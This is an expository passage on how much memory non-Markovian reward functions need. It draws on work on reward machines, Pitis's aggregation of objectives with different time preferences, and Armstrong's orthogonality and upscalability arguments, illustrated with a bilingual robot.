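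In general, a reward machine can treat two histories differently only if a finite set of regular expressions (patterns that a finite automaton can recognise) can distinguish them. *Reward Machines* gives the example that no reward machine can count how many times the robot has reached a state, which is true only if the count has no upper limit. A machine with 1,001 states can count the cat's meals from 0 to 1,000, and ten bits are enough to store its current state.

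Gaon and Brafman consider only rewards that an automaton can track, because they think an arbitrary function of the history is too complex to be useful in practice. This excludes a great many possible reward functions, but whether it excludes many goals that anyone might want depends on how much memory ordinary goals need.

### From one bit to a hundred million

A robot whose goal is to change language every time it speaks needs one bit of memory to record the last language it used. Rewarding only the first achievement of a goal also takes at most one extra bit, according to *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gretton, Price and Thiébaux, 2012).

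Suppose instead that the robot should always repeat the language it used 20 words ago. It must remember all of the last 20 languages, since each will eventually be 20 words old. Gretton and colleagues use this as their example of a short formula that needs many distinctions, because looking back k steps takes k bits. Twenty bits is very little memory, but it means 1,048,576 internal states, which is a lot for a planning method that goes through states one by one. Other methods treat each remembered language as a separate variable, without listing the combinations. They may also be able to ignore variables that matter only in situations a good policy would avoid.

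Keeping two running totals equal is harder, because no finite memory can check this for every possible history. Suppose the parents want their toddler to hear exactly as many Welsh words as English ones from a robot with m internal states. The robot could start by speaking any number of Welsh words from 0 to m. That gives m + 1 possible histories but only m states, so at least two histories must leave the robot in the same state. Suppose those two have 3 and 7 Welsh words. If the robot then speaks 3 English words, the totals are equal in the first case and 4 apart in the second, but its internal state is the same in both, so it can't tell whether the goal has been met.

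In practice, a 40-bit counter is enough. It can take more than a trillion values, so it can track a lead of about half a trillion words for either language. A robot that spoke one word a second without stopping would need over 17,000 years to exceed that lead.

If the robot does all the talking, it can achieve the goal with much less memory. It could alternate between the two languages word by word, starting with Welsh, so that Welsh is never more than one word ahead. It would then need only one bit, to record whether the totals are level. The robot needs a counter only if other people also talk to the toddler, or if it has to judge someone else's behaviour. Scoring every possible history can therefore take more memory than bringing about a good one.

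Each of these goals can be stated in a sentence. Suppose instead that someone divides all five-step histories into good and bad by tossing a coin for each one. There are 40⁵ = 102,400,000 such histories, and the robot needs one bit to record each result, or about 13 megabytes in all. Some divisions have shorter descriptions, such as "good if the first word is Welsh", but there are far fewer short descriptions than divisions, so fewer than one division in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits.

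| Goal | Memory of the past | Size of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Change language every time | 1 bit | a sentence |
| Repeat the language of 20 words ago | 20 bits | a sentence |
| Keep the two totals equal | 40 bits for a lead of half a trillion | a sentence |
| Match a random division of five-step histories | 27 bits | about 102 million bits |

A modern phone could easily store the random division for five steps. Storing it would take about 1.3 million gigabytes for ten steps, and about one bit for every atom in the observable universe for 50. Each extra step adds a fixed amount to the record of the past, but makes a rule without a pattern 40 times bigger.

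### Learning what to remember

An agent that has to learn a goal from rewards may struggle to discover what to remember, even when the goal needs little memory. Gaon and Brafman use programs to collect histories that did and didn't earn reward, then look for an automaton that separates them. They point out that finding the exact automaton from an arbitrary set of examples is computationally hard. The task is easier if the program can test histories of its choosing. One of their methods picks a sequence of events and keeps trying to make it happen, to see whether it earns reward. If an automaton can track the reward and the program never entirely stops trying any action, this method will eventually lead to the best policy, but it may take a very long time.

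A robot that already has the reward machine can learn more quickly. In one method from *Reward Machines*, the robot works out after each step what reward it would have received in every state of the machine. If it enters the office without coffee, it still learns how to get there with coffee. More states in the machine mean more situations to learn about, but the robot can learn something about all of them from each experience.

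These difficulties affect only agents that have to infer their goal from reward, unlike the planner that got its goal from a programmer.

### Combining a patient goal with an impatient one

Some goals seem to call for the whole history but need only a summary. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that cares about both work and play. A day of play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so future play counts for little. A day of work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

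| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But if it has no memory, tomorrow's choice looks exactly like today's, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

Someone who combines several objectives might reasonably want the combined preference to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, to be indifferent between two options whenever every objective is, and to be consistent over time, so that today's preferences about tomorrow match those held tomorrow. Pitis proves that, under mild technical conditions, no method that ignores history can guarantee all three properties if the objectives may have different discounts. If the discounts are equal, such a method can guarantee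 them.

The solution is for the agent to remember how far it has discounted each objective. Both weights start at 1. After each day, the agent multiplies the weight on play by 0.5 and the weight on work by 0.9. On the second day, working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68. So the agent starts working, as it had planned.

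Pitis's method therefore adds only one number for each objective to the state, instead of the full history. In the example, the agent could just count the days that have passed, because the weights depend on nothing else. It also doesn't need to store the weights very precisely. After 50 days, the weight on play is less than a trillionth of the weight on work, and an agent that rounded it down to zero would make the same choices.

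Pitis suggests that any advanced agent whose actions affect several people may need rewards that depend on the past. An everyday example would be a robot that works for a patient mother and an impatient father. If Pitis is right, useful goals will normally depend on the past, and agents may often need little memory to pursue them.

Too much memory can also be a drawback, because an agent that always updates its weights in this way keeps acting on its first-day preferences even if they have since changed. Pitis therefore proposes letting the influence of old preferences fade. In a variation where the agent gradually comes to value occasional play, following the first-day preferences exactly has a value of 3.200, measured by those preferences. Replacing a tenth of the old weights with current ones at each step has a value of 3.105 by the same measure, about 3 per cent less.

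### Goals too large for any agent

A reader of Armstrong's draft raised a broader objection to the orthogonality thesis. If every possible preference order over states of the world is a goal, there are uncountably many goals but only countably many finite descriptions. Almost all goals therefore have no finite description, so an agent with finite memory can't hold them.

The same argument works for histories. All finite histories can be put in a numbered list, and so can all finite descriptions that divide histories into good and bad. We can then define a new division that differs from the first description on the first history, from the second description on the second history, and so on. This division matches none of the listed descriptions, so it has no finite description.

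The counting argument validly proves that there are goals no finite agent can hold, however intelligent, and in a sense almost all goals are like this. It would refute the thesis if the thesis covered every goal, but Armstrong excludes goals that take five planets' worth of material to describe. The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms. If each atom could store one bit, five Earths could hold a random division of all 31-step histories, but not of all 32-step histories. A goal with no finite description wouldn't fit on any number of planets, so the argument rules out only goals that Armstrong had already excluded.

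If every mathematical ordering counts as a goal, "more or less any final goal" is an odd way to describe a tiny fraction of all goals. But nobody could specify a goal that has no finite description, let alone ask a machine to pursue it. The goals that people argue about, from paperclips to the welfare of all sentient beings, have short descriptions, even if some of those descriptions are vague.

The size limit also applies to goals that don't depend on the past. Suppose a robot's camera produces pictures of 100 dots, each black or white, and a goal depends only on the current picture. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible pictures, and storing a random division of them into good and bad would take that many bits, far more than all the world's disks could hold. A Markov reward can express this goal, but no robot could store it. The goal of changing language every time, which does depend on the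 past, takes only one bit. So the challenger can't use memory limits to argue that goals beyond Markov reward are the ones agents can't hold.

### A more intelligent agent with the same goal

The reader who raised the counting objection also suggested the upscalability thesis, which would survive that objection. The thesis is that if an agent with a certain goal is possible, then a significantly more intelligent agent with the same goal is possible too. This could be true even if agents could hold only a thousand goals, provided that greater intelligence never ruled any of them out.

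Memory requirements don't seem to prevent upscalability. A bigger robot can keep the smaller robot's note and use it the same way, so it can distinguish every pair of histories that the smaller one could. Armstrong describes an extreme case in which a supercomputer outside the universe predicts the future and advises an obedient agent inside it. Because the agent supplies the measurable goal, better predictions from the computer needn't change it.

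Preserving a goal is harder when an agent's senses improve than when its memory does. Suppose a robot wants to feed the cat, but its camera is too poor to tell the family's cat from the neighbour's. If an upgrade lets it tell them apart, its old goal doesn't settle whether the neighbour's cat should get dinner. The upgraded robot could preserve the goal exactly by keeping the old camera and feeding whatever looks like a cat through it. The upscalability claim is only that such a robot is possible, not that anyone would want one.

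A defender of the orthogonality thesis also has to show which goals are possible to begin with, because upscalability doesn't establish that. Armstrong argues that if we can build human-level AI at all, we could build one with any goal that a human being has ever had, however niche or bizarre. Together with upscalability, this would mean that superintelligent agents could have the goals of saints or of serial killers, so intelligence wouldn't guarantee decent values. The possible goals would also include the parents' wish, since two people already have it.

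A goal that one agent can hold may be impossible for an agent with less memory, so the reverse of upscalability is false. A robot with 10 bits of memory and no other record can't repeat the language used 20 words ago, but one with 20 spare bits can. More capacity therefore widens the range of goals an agent can hold, as Bostrom allowed. Disputes about superintelligence concern agents with high capacity, where extra memory adds goals without removing any. Anyone who expects intelligent agents to converge on a few goals would need extra memory to rule goals out.

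A large goal could still make an agent less capable by taking up memory that it would otherwise use to model the world. If two robots each have a 100-gigabyte disk and one needs 99 gigabytes for its goal, the other will probably make better plans. This counts against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis only if the handicap is worse than we would expect from the size of the goal.

*orthogonality is expensive*, a forum post that summarises an argument by a writer called Beren, describes a trade-off between general and specialised systems. On this view, full generality requires too many resources, so full orthogonality is only one end of a range of possible designs. This is plausible for a single machine that has to accept any goal its owner might choose, but the orthogonality thesis allows different agents for different goals. A robot that might later have to pursue any goal about the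 languages of its last 20 words must remember all 20 languages, whereas one that only ever has to change language can forget all but the last.

### Notebooks and rough counts

An agent can also store information outside itself. *Reward Machines* notes that going beyond what an automaton can track would require external memory, and leaves this for future work. With unlimited paper, a robot could count Welsh and English words forever. A real notebook has a limited number of pages, so the robot and its notebook together are still a finite machine, though one with far more states than the robot alone.

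Written records can greatly extend an agent's memory. In one of his arguments for the orthogonality thesis, Armstrong treats a whole human society as the agent. Societies keep track of debts and land ownership for centuries, using registers that no citizen could memorise. A goal that depends on a long history may therefore require more than one person can remember and still be practical for people who write things down.

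Approximation raises the harder question of whether an agent that loses count still has the same goal. Suppose the robot that wants equal totals of English and Welsh words has a counter that stops at 1,000 words in either direction. The grandmother visits and speaks so much Welsh that it gets 5,000 words ahead. After she leaves, the robot speaks 1,000 words of English, which returns its counter to zero, and it goes back to alternating even though Welsh is still 4,000 words ahead.

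We could find out what the robot wants by giving it a recording of the visit with the correct count. If it switches back to English, and perhaps asks for a bigger counter, that's good evidence that it wants equal totals but is bad at keeping track. If it ignores the recording because its counter already reads zero, it seems to care only about the counter.

An agent can have a goal without being able to compute how well it is doing. A father may want to give his two children equal attention over their childhood, even though he keeps no tally and couldn't reconstruct one. Bowling and colleagues' warning is about computing a reward, so it would rule out his goal only if having a goal required an accurate running score.

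This defence doesn't work for a random division of all 50-step histories. The father's goal is simple enough that he understands what would count as a mistake, and new evidence could show him that he had made one. A robot could store the verdicts on a few billion of the 10⁸⁰ histories and guess the rest, but no recording could correct its guesses, because neither the robot nor anyone else could store the full list of right answers.
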